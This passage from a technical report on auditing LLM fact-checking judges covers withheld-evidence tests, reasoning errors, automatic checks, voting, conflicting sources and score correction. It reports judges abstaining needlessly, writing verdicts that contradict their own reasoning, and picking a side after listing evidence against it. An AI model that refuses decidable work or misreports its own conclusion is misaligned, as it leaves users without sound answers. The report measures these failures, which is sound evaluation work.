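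Finding nothing either way counts more against a claim when nobody would bother to deny it if it were false. Suppose 63% of the claims of some kind are true, and a search would support 90% of the true ones but contradict only 10% of the false ones. If the search finds nothing either way, the chance that a claim is true drops from 63% to 16%. If the search would support only 30% of the true claims, the chance drops only to 57%. Few judges have any estimate of these rates, so it is usually safer to treat finding nothing as uninformative.

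Saeed and Razniewski's judge has three verdicts (supported, refuted and insufficient), and it must always choose "insufficient" when the evidence doesn't address the claim. One example in its instructions is the claim that a school was founded in 1920. A page that gives the year as 1850 refutes the claim, but a page that only places the school in Paris is insufficient. As a backup, a program searches the judge's explanations for phrases like "does not mention" and changes "refuted" to "insufficient" when it finds one. It changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

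The rule didn't fully solve the problem. A human annotator reviewed 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, and agreed least often with the "refuted" verdicts. The paper reports 81.8% agreement for these, or 27 of 33, but also reports that the annotator labeled only 24 claims "refuted". If the second figure is right, agreement was at most 24 of 33, or 73%. Saeed and Razniewski explain that people and the judge most often disagree over whether a text contradicts a claim or just fails to mention it.

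The rule can also be too strict. If an actor isn't on a complete cast list, that is good evidence that the actor wasn't in the film, even without an explicit statement.

A judge can also accept an outdated document because a record lists no replacement for it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell that a cited document was no longer in force, using a record of which documents had replaced others. With a correct record, the judges did nearly as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers deleted some of the entries, the judges caught markedly fewer of the documents those entries covered than they had from the texts alone. This happened even when the record showed only that no replacement was listed, which was true.

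Labelling the record unverified or incomplete removed most of this loss for three of the four judges, but the judges also raised false alarms again, as they had when given only the texts. An evidence packet should therefore describe how thorough the search was. For example, a note such as "Three snippets from one query, no pages opened" gives the judge a reason not to draw strong conclusions from what is missing.

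### Taking the evidence away

In their study of where fact-checking errors arise, Pavlíček and colleagues describe an early test in which Atanasova and colleagues deleted parts of the evidence to see whether fact-checking models would detect the gaps. How well the models did depended on what was missing.

Joren and colleagues (2025) classified the text retrieved for each question as sufficient or insufficient to answer it. When the text was insufficient, large models tended to answer incorrectly instead of abstaining. Small models abstained or made mistakes even when the text was sufficient. Models also often answered correctly without sufficient text, because they had learned the answer in training.

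Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, ran a newer version of the test on judges that read a fixed packet. They prepared two packets of the same size for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims. One contained the annotators' evidence, mixed with passages written for other claims. The other contained only passages written for other claims, which the researchers chose for their similar wording, so they looked relevant.

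The instructions told the judges to use only the packet and not to fill gaps from memory. The judges could also answer that there wasn't enough information, which was the expected verdict for every claim in the second condition. Two versions of Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, still decided some of the claims:

| Annotated evidence removed | 9B judge | 27B judge |
|---|---|---|
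| Claims decided, out of 300 | 43 | 21 |
| Decided as refuted | 32 | 14 |
| Decided as supported | 11 | 7 |
| Verdict matched the dataset's label | 27 | 17 |
| Same verdict as with the evidence | 33 | 17 |

These 43 and 21 verdicts aren't all errors. In the sample, 35% of claims were labelled supported and 35% refuted, so random verdicts would have matched the label about 15 times out of 43 and 7 times out of 21. The judges did much better than that, so they must have had some information. They may have remembered the facts despite the instructions, or a passage written for another claim may have been relevant to the one they were judging. The test therefore measures how often a judge decides without the evidence that the annotators relied on, not how often it is wrong.

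Auditors should worry about correct verdicts too, because the judge may have answered from memory. Such a judge will be just as confident after the fact has changed, and its explanation may cite passages that did not affect its verdict.

Requiring quotations doesn't prevent this. The researchers also tested a procedure in which two model roles propose quotations for or against a claim, a program checks that the quotations are genuine, and a third role decides what they establish. With the 9B model in every role and the evidence removed, this procedure still decided 38 of the 300 claims.

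One of them was the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The packet included a passage that traced an unrelated news story to "a prank website called React 365". Both proposing roles quoted the passage against the claim, the checking role agreed, and the procedure ruled the claim refuted. The quotation was genuine, but it had only the number 365 in common with the claim. Both single judges declined to decide the claim.

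When the evidence was missing, the 27B judge decided half as many claims as the 9B judge, the opposite of what Joren and colleagues found about size. It also decided less often when it had the evidence, so it may be more cautious in general. Model size alone doesn't predict how a judge will behave when evidence is missing.

### A test with four packets

An auditor can extend the withheld-evidence test by showing the judge the same answers with four different packets of evidence. This is meant to separate the effects of the judge's memory, the answers' plausibility and evidence that doesn't address the question.

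1. Choose 100 questions that have a single, recently checked answer. For each, write one right answer and one plausible wrong answer in the same style. Half of the answers are then wrong, so a judge that accepts or rejects everything scores only 50%.
2. Build a full packet that settles the question. Someone who doesn't know the answer should be able to grade both candidate answers from it.
3. Make a partial packet by removing only the deciding fact. For the Donnie Yen question, it would keep the film and its cast but nothing about tournaments.
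4. Make an unrelated packet from passages written for other questions, with the same number of passages and about the same length. Check that none of them bears on the answer.
5. Make an empty packet that states that the search returned nothing.
6. Run the judge's final step on all 800 combinations, and record how often it accepts, rejects and abstains for right and wrong answers separately. If the judge also reads reflections, as SAGE does, generate new ones from each packet. An old reflection could reveal the fact that the auditor removed.

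With the full packet, the judge should accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. With the other three packets, it should abstain. The numbers below are invented to show how to read the results for a judge that can abstain.

| Packet | Right answers: accepted / rejected / abstained | Wrong answers: accepted / rejected / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 91 / 4 / 5 | 5 / 89 / 6 |
| Partial | 28 / 47 / 25 | 15 / 61 / 24 |
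| Unrelated | 24 / 16 / 60 | 12 / 27 / 61 |
| Empty | 33 / 5 / 62 | 13 / 24 / 63 |

When the judge was given an empty packet, and so had no evidence, it accepted 13 wrong answers, probably because they seemed plausible. It also accepted 20 more right answers than wrong ones, and most of that difference probably comes from what it learned in training. The auditor can check this by repeating the test with facts that are newer than the judge's training. The difference should then disappear. If it doesn't, the wrong answers are probably too easy to spot without evidence.

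This judge's biggest problem was with the partial packet, where it rejected 47 right answers, compared with 5 when the packet was empty. The passages didn't contradict any of those answers, so the judge was treating a lack of support as refutation. With 100 answers in each group, the margin of error is at most about 10 points either way, far too small to explain the gap. The obvious next step is to try a rule like the one in *LLMpedia* and run the judge again on the same packets.

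The rates for the full packet act as a control. If a new instruction reduces the 47 false rejections but also makes the judge start abstaining when the evidence is complete, the judge may just have become more cautious.

An auditor should run a judge that has only two verdicts, like SAGE, once with its normal output and once with "not enough evidence" added. Comparing the runs answer by answer shows which verdict the judge gives when it can't abstain. If it had rejected most of the answers it now abstains on, the two-way verdict was producing false rejections like the one in the Donnie Yen case. If it had accepted most of them, it was relying on memory or plausibility, and the auditor should also remove the instruction that lets it use its own knowledge. That may not be enough, since the Qwen judges decided some claims even though their instructions ruled out memory.

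## When the evidence is sufficient and the conclusion is wrong

The largest group in SAGE's error analysis was reasoning errors, in which the judge has enough evidence but still gives the wrong verdict.

### Six errors from one packet

Suppose the evidence packet for the two tennis players from the earlier SAGE run contains two facts: Sherwood Stewart was born on June 6, 1946, and Javier Frana on December 25, 1966. A judge could misuse this packet in at least six ways. The errors below are invented.

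| Error | Question and candidate answer | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Near-match taken as a match | When was Stewart born? June 16, 1946 | Accepts the answer because the month and year agree |
| Fact attached to the wrong person | What year was Stewart born? 1966 | Accepts the answer because 1966 appears in the packet |
| Broken chain of steps | Who was born first? Stewart | Finds both dates, treats 1966 as the earlier one and rejects the answer |
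| Rejection for lack of identical wording | Is Stewart older than Frana? Yes | Rejects the answer because no passage calls Stewart older |
| Verdict that contradicts the reasoning | Who was born first? Stewart | Explains that Stewart was born first, then rules the answer wrong |
| Needless abstention | Who was born first? Stewart | Declines to rule because no passage compares the two men |

Near-matches and misattached facts tend to make a judge accept wrong answers, because those answers share words or numbers with the evidence. A judge that requires identical wording will often abstain needlessly if abstaining is allowed, and will probably reject right answers if it has only two verdicts.

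### Was Marconi first?

Badshah and colleagues illustrate reasoning errors with the Marconi case, in which SAGE rejected Guglielmo Marconi as the first person to communicate by wireless telegraphy. They say SAGE didn't properly distinguish the first communication from the first practical system. But SAGE made that distinction in the published record. In its first search, it found Marconi credited with a practical system, and in its reflection it noted that the question was about the first communication. It then searched for wireless experiments before Marconi and rejected him because of what it found. Badshah and colleagues also write that SAGE concluded Marconi was first, although the recorded verdict is "False".

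The reference answer may be wrong. The paper counts the verdict as a false rejection, so most of the human raters must have accepted Marconi, and they judged mainly by the reference. But the packet is evidence only that Marconi created the first practical system, not that he was the first to communicate. If someone else sent a message earlier, the reference is wrong and SAGE was right to reject the answer.

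SAGE's evidence for an earlier message is thin, though. The summary describes Jagadish Chandra Bose's 1895 experiment as a demonstration of electromagnetic wave transmission, which doesn't necessarily involve sending a message. Telegraphy on ships in 1891 would count as communication, but the summary names no ship, operator or source, and the published record includes no third search to check the report. This evidence casts doubt on Marconi's claim without establishing who came first. "Not enough evidence" would have been a better verdict than "wrong", but it isn't one of the verdicts SAGE can give.

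Before calling this a reasoning error, an auditor should decide what counts as communication and check the 1891 report. If the report is true, the reference answer is wrong. If it is false and a bare signal doesn't count as communication, Marconi may be the right answer, and SAGE's mistake was to rely on a bad source.

### The Labor Day claim

Pavlíček and colleagues, who traced evidence from the store to the verdict, report a clearer error. One claim from the FEVER dataset was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The evidence packet contained a sentence describing the holiday as honouring those contributions.

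The judge, the 9B version of Qwen 3.5, correctly marked the passage as refuting the claim and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted. But it wrote "supported" in the verdict field. An automatic check then found no passage that backed this verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

The judge reached the right conclusion but recorded the opposite as its final verdict. The error is visible only in the intermediate output, so the judge looks too cautious to anyone who reads the verdict alone.

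The same contradiction appeared in five of the judge's wrong verdicts. Each time, the judge correctly concluded that the claim was false but gave the verdict "supported". Two of the claims contained a negation, like "incapable of" in the Labor Day claim. Perhaps the judge sometimes assesses the positive version of such a claim (that the holiday honours workers), finds it true and doesn't reverse the result.

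Other models make this mistake too. When ten judges read the same packets, the automatic checks found 27 verdicts that contradicted every passage the judge had assessed with confidence. Eight of the ten judges gave at least one such verdict. In 19 of the 27 cases, the judge's own assessments of the passages supported the correct verdict.

### Abstaining with the answer in hand

The Labor Day claim was one of 34 that annotators had labelled supported or refuted but that received a final verdict of "not enough information". For 33 of them, the packet contained all the reference evidence. The judge abstained on 15 of those 33, and the automatic checks overturned its verdict on the other 18.

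| Why the claim ended as "not enough information" | Claims |
|---|---|
| **The judge abstained** | **15** |
| It wanted an explicit statement instead of an inference | 5 |
| It didn't resolve an unusual paraphrase | 2 |
| It didn't accept a satirical or fabricated origin as refutation | 4 |
| It didn't take a step of arithmetic or evaluation | 4 |
| **The checks overturned its verdict** | **18** |
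| The verdict contradicted the reasoning | 5 |
| The verdict was right, but no passage carried a matching mark | 3 |
| The claim seemed to report someone's words, and a second review withheld approval | 8 |
| The judge declared a conflict without evidence on both sides | 2 |

The split into 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved output. The finer categories are less certain, because the language model Claude proposed them and nobody independently checked them.

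Some abstentions are hard to defend. For one claim about a percentage, the packet gave both counts needed to calculate it, but the judge didn't divide one by the other. For two other claims, the judge treated the odd phrase "started living" as ambiguous, although the evidence gave the person's birth date.

Other disagreements depend on how much inference a judge should allow. A passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, and the annotators took this to refute the claim that it was a horror film. The judge reasonably didn't, since a film can be both. Similarly, a story's origin on a satirical website is good reason to disbelieve it, but doesn't strictly prove that the event never happened. Human fact-checkers normally treat such stories as false, so a judge that has to match their verdicts needs instructions that allow it to do the same.

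### Automatic checks and what they cost

The checks in this system are meant to ensure that every decided verdict rests on a passage a reader can inspect. There are four:

1. Matching passage. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge marked the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or higher.
2. Coverage. For "supported", the judge must also report that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts.
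3. Conflict. If the judge marks passages in opposite directions, its verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
4. Attribution. If the claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced", a second model call examines whether the passages establish who made the statement, what it was and when.

A verdict that fails a check becomes "not enough information". Over all 293 claims, the checks overturned 24 verdicts when the judge worked from the small stores of selected evidence:

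| Check | Verdicts overturned | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching passage | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The checks reduced the number of correct verdicts from 220 to 215. The combined number did not fall on the two Wikipedia datasets, but it fell from 71 to 65 out of 100 on the real-world claims of AVeriTeC.

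Most of the damage came from the attribution check, which runs when a claim contains a word from a list of reporting verbs. The judge correctly refuted a claim that officials "had declared" a first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County by March 11, 2020, using a passage that reported zero confirmed cases on that date. But the word "declared" set off the check, and the verdict was lost. A claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states" also set it off, because the program mistook "states" for a verb.

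The matching-passage check detected the contradiction in the Labor Day case but only abstained in response. If the program had instead adopted the verdict implied by the judge's marks on the passages, it would have corrected all five errors of this kind. Across the ten judges, the same repair would have produced the reference label in 19 of the 27 cases. A contradiction is a good reason to re-examine a reply, but discarding the whole reply also loses the part that is correct.

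The checks' effect on accuracy also depends on the judge. Across the ten models, they overturned 114 verdicts. Of these, 57 had been right, and only 22 became right. The net effect ranged from four more correct verdicts for one judge to 15 fewer for another. The judge with 15 fewer often ruled a claim supported while also reporting that the evidence covered too little of it. The coverage check, which changed nothing in the main comparison, therefore overturned many of its verdicts.

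A rule can prevent a verdict even when all the evidence points the same way. Pavlíček and colleagues' study of model size and fixed evidence included the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's economic output. The evidence packet gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and three different judges refuted the claim. The researchers also tested six versions of a procedure in which several model roles propose and audit quotations, and all six abstained. In one, the auditing model agreed that the figures refuted the claim, but a rule blocked the finding because the claim didn't specify a time period.

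A judge should still have some checks, because a verdict that nobody can trace to a passage is of limited use even if it is right. But each check has its own error rate, which an auditor can measure only by saving the verdict before and after the check. Otherwise, the attribution check's mistakes will look like overcaution by the judge.

### Does a larger model judge better?

The obvious remedy for a judge that reasons badly is a stronger model. Pavlíček and colleagues compared several models on the 300 AVeriTeC claims from their withheld-evidence test, using the packets that contained the annotators' evidence. Of these claims, 105 were labeled supported, 105 refuted, 45 not enough information and 45 conflicting evidence.

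| Judge | Right, out of 300 | Answered "not enough information" | Decided and wrong | Accuracy when it decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 186 | 93 | 50 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 156 | 151 | 28 | 81% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 157 | 139 | 38 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5, 30B | 99 | 218 | 22 | 72% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B, five votes | 196 | 88 | 49 | 77% |

The larger Qwen model got 30 fewer claims right than the smaller one, mainly because it abstained much more often. A slightly higher share of its decisions were right, and it made 28 wrong decisions, compared with the smaller model's 50.

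One claim was that two named men who threw bacon at a mosque had each received eight months in jail. The packet contained a passage about a pair who threw bacon at a man and received that sentence, but it didn't name them. The 9B judge treated the missing names as a minor gap and ruled the claim supported, which matched the reference. The 27B judge abstained because it couldn't link the names to the event. That reading is stricter, and the instructions called for evidence of the whole claim.

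Which judge is better therefore depends on the claims. The 9B judge was right on 69.5% of the supported and refuted claims and 73.3% of those with not enough information. The 27B judge was right on 55.7% and 84.4%. If a share *u* of the claims can't be decided, and none have conflicting evidence, the two judges are equally accurate when

0.695(1 − u) + 0.733u = 0.557(1 − u) + 0.844u

which gives a *u* of about 0.55. The larger judge would score higher only if more than about 55% of the claims were undecidable. Someone who minds wrong decisions much more than abstentions might still prefer it on the original sample.

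The 27B judge abstained on 59 of the 105 supported claims. If it had to choose between two verdicts under instructions like SAGE's, many of those abstentions could become false rejections.

In the ten-judge comparison, a 122B Qwen model scored higher than the 9B model on FEVER (84% to 80%) but lower on AVeriTeC (66% to 72%). Replacing a judge with a larger model, without changing anything else, can therefore lower the score. This doesn't show that larger models reason worse, because the researchers had developed the judge's instructions on the 9B model and ran every model in a compressed form with its reasoning output turned off. A prompt that explained how much inference to allow might remove most of the difference.

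### Asking the same judge five times

The last row of the table shows a method that needs fewer resources. The 9B judge read each packet five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and the majority verdict became its final answer. Ties were treated as "not enough information".

Voting corrected 17 of the single judge's verdicts and made 7 correct ones wrong, a gain of 3.3 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 6.7) for about five times as many model calls. All five verdicts agreed on 200 of the claims. On the other 100, even the order of the passages may have affected at least one verdict, though some of the disagreement could also be ordinary variation between runs.

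A vote helps when the judge's errors vary from one reading to the next. If the judge misreads a passage the same way every time, all five votes will be wrong. The single verdict and the vote were both wrong on 94 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 81 of them. In an earlier comparison on 100 claims, with evidence retrieved from archived web pages, a vote of eight verdicts got 48 right and a single verdict got 50.

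Mixing models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. The 27B Qwen judge and the Gemma judge come from different developers, yet on the 124 claims that both got wrong, they gave the same wrong verdict 115 times. The two Qwen models, which differ in size, made less similar errors. Anyone assembling a panel of judges should therefore measure how much the judges' errors overlap.

### Newer and stronger judges

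All the models in that comparison are small enough to run on one machine. *ContextualJudgeBench*, a benchmark published in 2025, tested more powerful models on about 2,000 pairs of responses to questions with supplied documents. A judge passed a pair only if it chose the better response in both orders. OpenAI's o1, now an old model, did best, passing about 55% of the pairs, while random guessing would pass 25%. The benchmark also covers completeness and conciseness, so a failure isn't always a mistake about the facts.

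In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested two proprietary models from 2026 and two open-weight models as judges. The judges did not search. They read the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected, with no distracting passages added. On 100 claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 87% and GPT-5.6 Terra on 80%. The 9B judge scored lower, at 69.5%, but it judged different claims, under different instructions and with irrelevant passages among the evidence.

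So even these models made mistakes on 13% to 20% of claims when they were given the evidence. Xu had turned off their reasoning or set it to the minimum, which probably held them back. Both models are also older than GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the judges in the mutual fund and solar-cell studies. Those studies don't test reasoning from complete evidence as cleanly, so it is still unclear how well the strongest current models do on this task with their reasoning turned on.

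### When sources disagree

In the cases so far, the evidence has mostly supported one answer. When sources conflict, the judge has to decide which to rely on or conclude that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

In an example from Badshah and colleagues, the question was "Do Lush and P.O.D. both consist of four band members?" and the candidate answer was yes. Every source listed four members for P.O.D., but the sources on Lush differed. The first search found one source that listed four members and another that mentioned two. The second search found one that described an original group of five, including Meriel Barham, and another that described a group of four in which Phil King later replaced Steve Rippon. SAGE ruled the answer wrong, which Badshah and colleagues count as a false rejection.

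The record is inconsistent here too. According to the second reflection, the model concluded that both bands had four members, which would make the answer right. This comment seems to be one of those somebody added later, so it isn't clear why SAGE rejected the answer.

The sources may not conflict. If Barham left early, Lush had five members at first and four afterwards, and the source that mentions two people may not list the whole band. The question doesn't specify a date, but "four" is a reasonable answer for the lineup that included Rippon or King. The judge could have worked this out by putting the reports in chronological order, which was the purpose of its second query, for a timeline of the band's members.

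Many disagreements between sources result from differences in dates or definitions like this. In others, one source is wrong, and the judge needs some idea of which sources to trust. SAGE does not measure credibility. It relies on agreement between sources and on follow-up searches, and Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot discount several sources that repeat the same error.

The summary step makes the problem worse. Its instructions don't ask the model to keep the names of the sources, and the sample output refers to them only as "Result 1" and "Result 2". SAGE may therefore be unable to tell an official record from a fan page when it gives its verdict.

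Counting sources is a poor substitute for weighing them. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, which seem equally likely before the search. Three websites give A, and each is right 80% of the time. An official record, right 95% of the time, gives B. If all four sources are independent,

odds of A to B = (0.8 / 0.2)³ × (0.05 / 0.95) = 64 / 19

and A has a 77% chance of being right. But if two of the websites copied the third, they add no information. The odds are then 4 to 19, and the chance that A is right drops to 17%. A judge that sees only three sources against one can't tell these situations apart.

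*SealQA*, a 2025 benchmark, contains questions for which web searches tend to return conflicting or unhelpful results. On its hardest set, OpenAI's o3 answered only about 17% of the questions correctly, even with search tools. The benchmark tests answering rather than judging, and checking a proposed answer may be easier than finding one. But a judge that runs its own searches would have to sort through the same results.

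### Seeing the conflict and ignoring it

Xu studied judges that could rule that a claim was supported, was refuted, had conflicting evidence or lacked enough evidence. Xu calls it a "cherry-pick override" when a judge rules a claim supported or refuted even though annotators labelled the evidence conflicting.

One example is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The annotators' evidence refuted the claim for healthy people in general, but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models judged the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

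The newer judges also picked a side on many of the 150 claims with conflicting evidence:

| Judge | Picked a side despite the conflict | Right on supported and refuted claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 68% |

The instructions pushed the judges hard toward a verdict of "conflicting". They listed the conditions for that verdict, told the judges not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". When Xu used neutral instructions instead, the judges picked a side on 59% to 64% of these claims.

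A judge that picks a side when the evidence conflicts may have missed the conflict, or it may have detected it and picked a side anyway. To find out which, Xu gave each judge the same claim and evidence in a new conversation and asked only whether the evidence contained both support and refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. Both rarely reported a conflict for claims where they had correctly ruled for one side (7.5% and 11.6%), so they weren't just answering yes to the question. The other two judges often missed conflicts they had reported earlier, so Xu drew no conclusion about them.

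This shows that the two judges could recognize the conflict when asked, but not that they had recognized it when they gave the verdict. A second experiment tested this more directly by having the judges list the evidence for and against each claim, then give a verdict with the list still in context. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on 27 of the conflicting claims, and in 18 of those it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 picked a side on 33 and had listed evidence for the other side in 23 of them.

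Voting can hide a conflict that one judge noticed. All three votes were available for 27 cases where the older panel picked a side. The judges were unanimous in 14 of these, and in the other 13, two judges outvoted a third that had declined to pick a side. A rule that lets a single judge block a one-sided verdict by voting "conflicting" reduced these errors from 18.7% to 10.0% of the conflicting claims. But correct verdicts on the supported and refuted claims also fell, from 78% to 67%.

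These rates depend on the dataset's labels, and "conflicting" is probably the least certain one. Many people would call the mask claim false, since it is a general statement and the exception concerns a small group. AVeriTeC doesn't report how well annotators agreed on this label, and Xu began an independent review but didn't finish it. The finding that judges listed evidence against their own verdicts is more secure, because it depends less on whether "conflicting" was the right label.

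The 27B Qwen judge is cautious and these judges are overconfident, which also suggests that no single instruction will suit every model. Telling a judge to be more decisive might reduce needless abstention in one model but increase cherry-picking in another.

### Tests for faulty reasoning

An auditor can test a judge's reasoning by running only the final step on complete evidence, such as the full packets from the four-packet test.

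One test is to change a single decisive detail in a copy of each packet so that the correct verdict reverses. With the tennis players, changing Stewart's birth year from 1946 to 1976 makes "Stewart was born first" wrong. The judge passes only if it gets both versions right, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. If it gives the same verdict both times, it either overlooked the detail or answered from memory. Invented people and places make it easier to tell which, because the judge has no memorized facts about them.

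Other changes can target particular errors:

| Change to the packet | Correct verdict on "Stewart was born first" | Error it tests for |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two birth dates | Changes to wrong | Fact attached to the wrong person |
| Give Stewart's age on the day Frana was born instead of his birth date | Stays right | Broken chain of steps |
| Replace "was born" with "came into the world" | Stays right | Dependence on identical wording |
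| Change Stewart's birthday from June 6 to June 16 | Stays right | Reaction to an irrelevant detail |

Changes to the evidence that should leave the verdict the same are as important as changes that should reverse it. If a test used only the second kind, a judge that becomes suspicious of any unusual packet of evidence would seem to reason well.

An auditor can test whether passage order affects the verdict by running each packet several times with the decisive passage at the beginning, in the middle and at the end. The auditor should also repeat one order unchanged, since the 9B judge sometimes gave different verdicts on identical requests. If verdicts change more often between orders than between repeats, the order matters. Comparing accuracy by position shows whether the judge favours what it reads first, as SAGE seemed to do with conflicting sources.

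To check whether a judge's verdict follows from its reasons, a reviewer can remove the verdict from the reply and ask someone who hasn't seen it which verdict the explanation supports. That reader should be allowed to answer "neither", because some explanations don't support any verdict. If the reader picks the opposite verdict, the judge has contradicted itself, as in the Labor Day case. If the reasons and the verdict agree but both are wrong, the judge misinterpreted the evidence.

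The order of the verdict and the explanation in a judge's reply may matter. SAGE's sample output puts the decision first. A language model writes from beginning to end, so a judge that follows the sample commits to a verdict before writing its reasons. Xu's judges wrote their reasoning first. Xu found that gpt-oss-120b gave its chosen verdict a probability of at least 0.99998 every time, which suggests that the written reasoning had already determined the verdict. An auditor can test the effect of order by running the same packets with the two fields in each order and counting the contradictions.

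Swapping source names can test whether a judge weighs credibility when evidence conflicts. In the first version of the evidence packet, an official record supports one answer and an anonymous forum post supports another. The second version swaps the names of the sources and leaves the text unchanged. A judge that weighs credibility should change its verdict, or at least become less certain. If neither happens, it is probably responding to the wording or order of the passages. In a third version, several websites repeat the forum post and cite it as their source, which tests whether the judge mistakes copies for independent confirmation.

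## Deciding which verdicts to use, and correcting the scores

An auditor who has measured a judge's error rates can correct the overall score the judge gives a model, even without knowing which verdicts are wrong. But anyone who has to act on individual verdicts needs a way to keep the ones that are likely to be right and send the rest to human reviewers.

### How judge errors distort a score

Suppose a model answers a share *p* of the questions correctly, and the judge accepts a share *a* of the right answers and rejects a share *r* of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts this share of all answers:

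q = a·p + (1 − r)(1 − p)

The first term covers right answers and the second covers false acceptances. Benchmark reports often present *q* as if it were *p*. To recover *p*, solve the equation:

p = (q + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

In this invented example, the judge is better at spotting model B's wrong answers than model A's, perhaps because A's are more plausible.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
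| True accuracy, *p* | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Right answers accepted, *a* | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Wrong answers rejected, *r* | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Judge's score, *q* | 0.625 | 0.568 |

B is the better model, but the judge scores A almost six points higher. The correction gives 0.325 / 0.65 = 0.50 for A and 0.4675 / 0.85 = 0.55 for B, which correctly ranks B first.

### A matching score with wrong verdicts

GPT-3.5 scored its own HotpotQA answers at 0.86 without search, while the GPT-4 grader scored them at 0.50, which shows how large the distortion can be. The table's caption in the SAGE paper describes 0.86 as how often the judge agreed with the grader, but the paper's text treats the figures in that column as the scores that judges gave. The text must be right, because another table puts GPT-3.5's agreement with the grader at 0.58.

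The two tables together give the judge's error rates. If *g* is the judge's agreement with the grader, then g = a·p + r(1 − p), and solving this with the equation for *q* gives both *a* and *r*.

| GPT-3.5 judging its own HotpotQA answers | Without search | With SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Score (the grader gave 0.50) | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Agreement with the grader | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Right answers accepted, *a* | 0.94 | 0.70 |
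| Wrong answers rejected, *r* | 0.22 | 0.70 |

SAGE gives the same score as the grader, although three in ten of its verdicts differ from the grader's. The false acceptances and false rejections happen to cancel out because half of the answers are right. With the same error rates, SAGE would give a score of only 0.62 to a model that was right 80% of the time. Close scores are therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right, although Badshah and colleagues cite them as a sign that SAGE tracks reference-based grading.

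In the same tables, the ranking of two models on FreshQA changes with the scorer. The grader gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.54 and GPT-4o-mini 0.45, while GPT-4o-mini, as the SAGE judge, gave Gemini 0.54 and itself 0.57. With 300 questions, the three-point lead could easily be chance, and outdated references may explain part of the change. But the judge also seems to have treated the two models differently, accepting about 89% of its own right answers and 77% of Gemini's.

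### How far to trust a corrected score

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for disease screening, where an imperfect test misstates how many people are ill. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval. The interval has to allow for two sources of error, because the judge grades a limited number of answers and people label only some of them to estimate *a* and *r*. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected score is

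[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·r(1 − r)/m₀ + p²·a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + r − 1)²

where *n* is the number of answers the judge grades, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the numbers of wrong and right answers that people have labelled.

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers from each model in the example, and people label 100 right and 100 wrong answers from each. The corrected scores are 50% ± 9 points for A and 55% ± 5.5 points for B. B leads by 5 points ± 10.5, so the comparison is inconclusive. The raw scores wrongly show A ahead by 5.8 points ± 4.3, a lead that looks conclusive.

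People have to label 200 answers to correct the judge's scores. They could instead label 200 random answers and report the share that are right, without using the judge. The margin would be about 7 points, which is narrower than the corrected judge's margin for model A and wider than its margin for model B. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives the narrower margin, assuming that it can grade an unlimited number of answers. If *a* and *r* are equal, both must be at least about 0.85. If both are 0.90, the judge's margin is narrower only when the model's true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%.

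None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met it. If SAGE's errors are evenly balanced, its best result on AmbigQA (about 96% of verdicts right) comfortably meets the condition, and its best on HotpotQA (about 85%) is borderline.

Measuring *a* and *r* once and using them for every model saves labels, but it can make the comparison between models less accurate. In the example, a shared *r* of 0.80 would give A a corrected score of 0.567 and B 0.490, widening A's false lead from 5.8 points to 7.7.

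Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Mistral Large judged the answers. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
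| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

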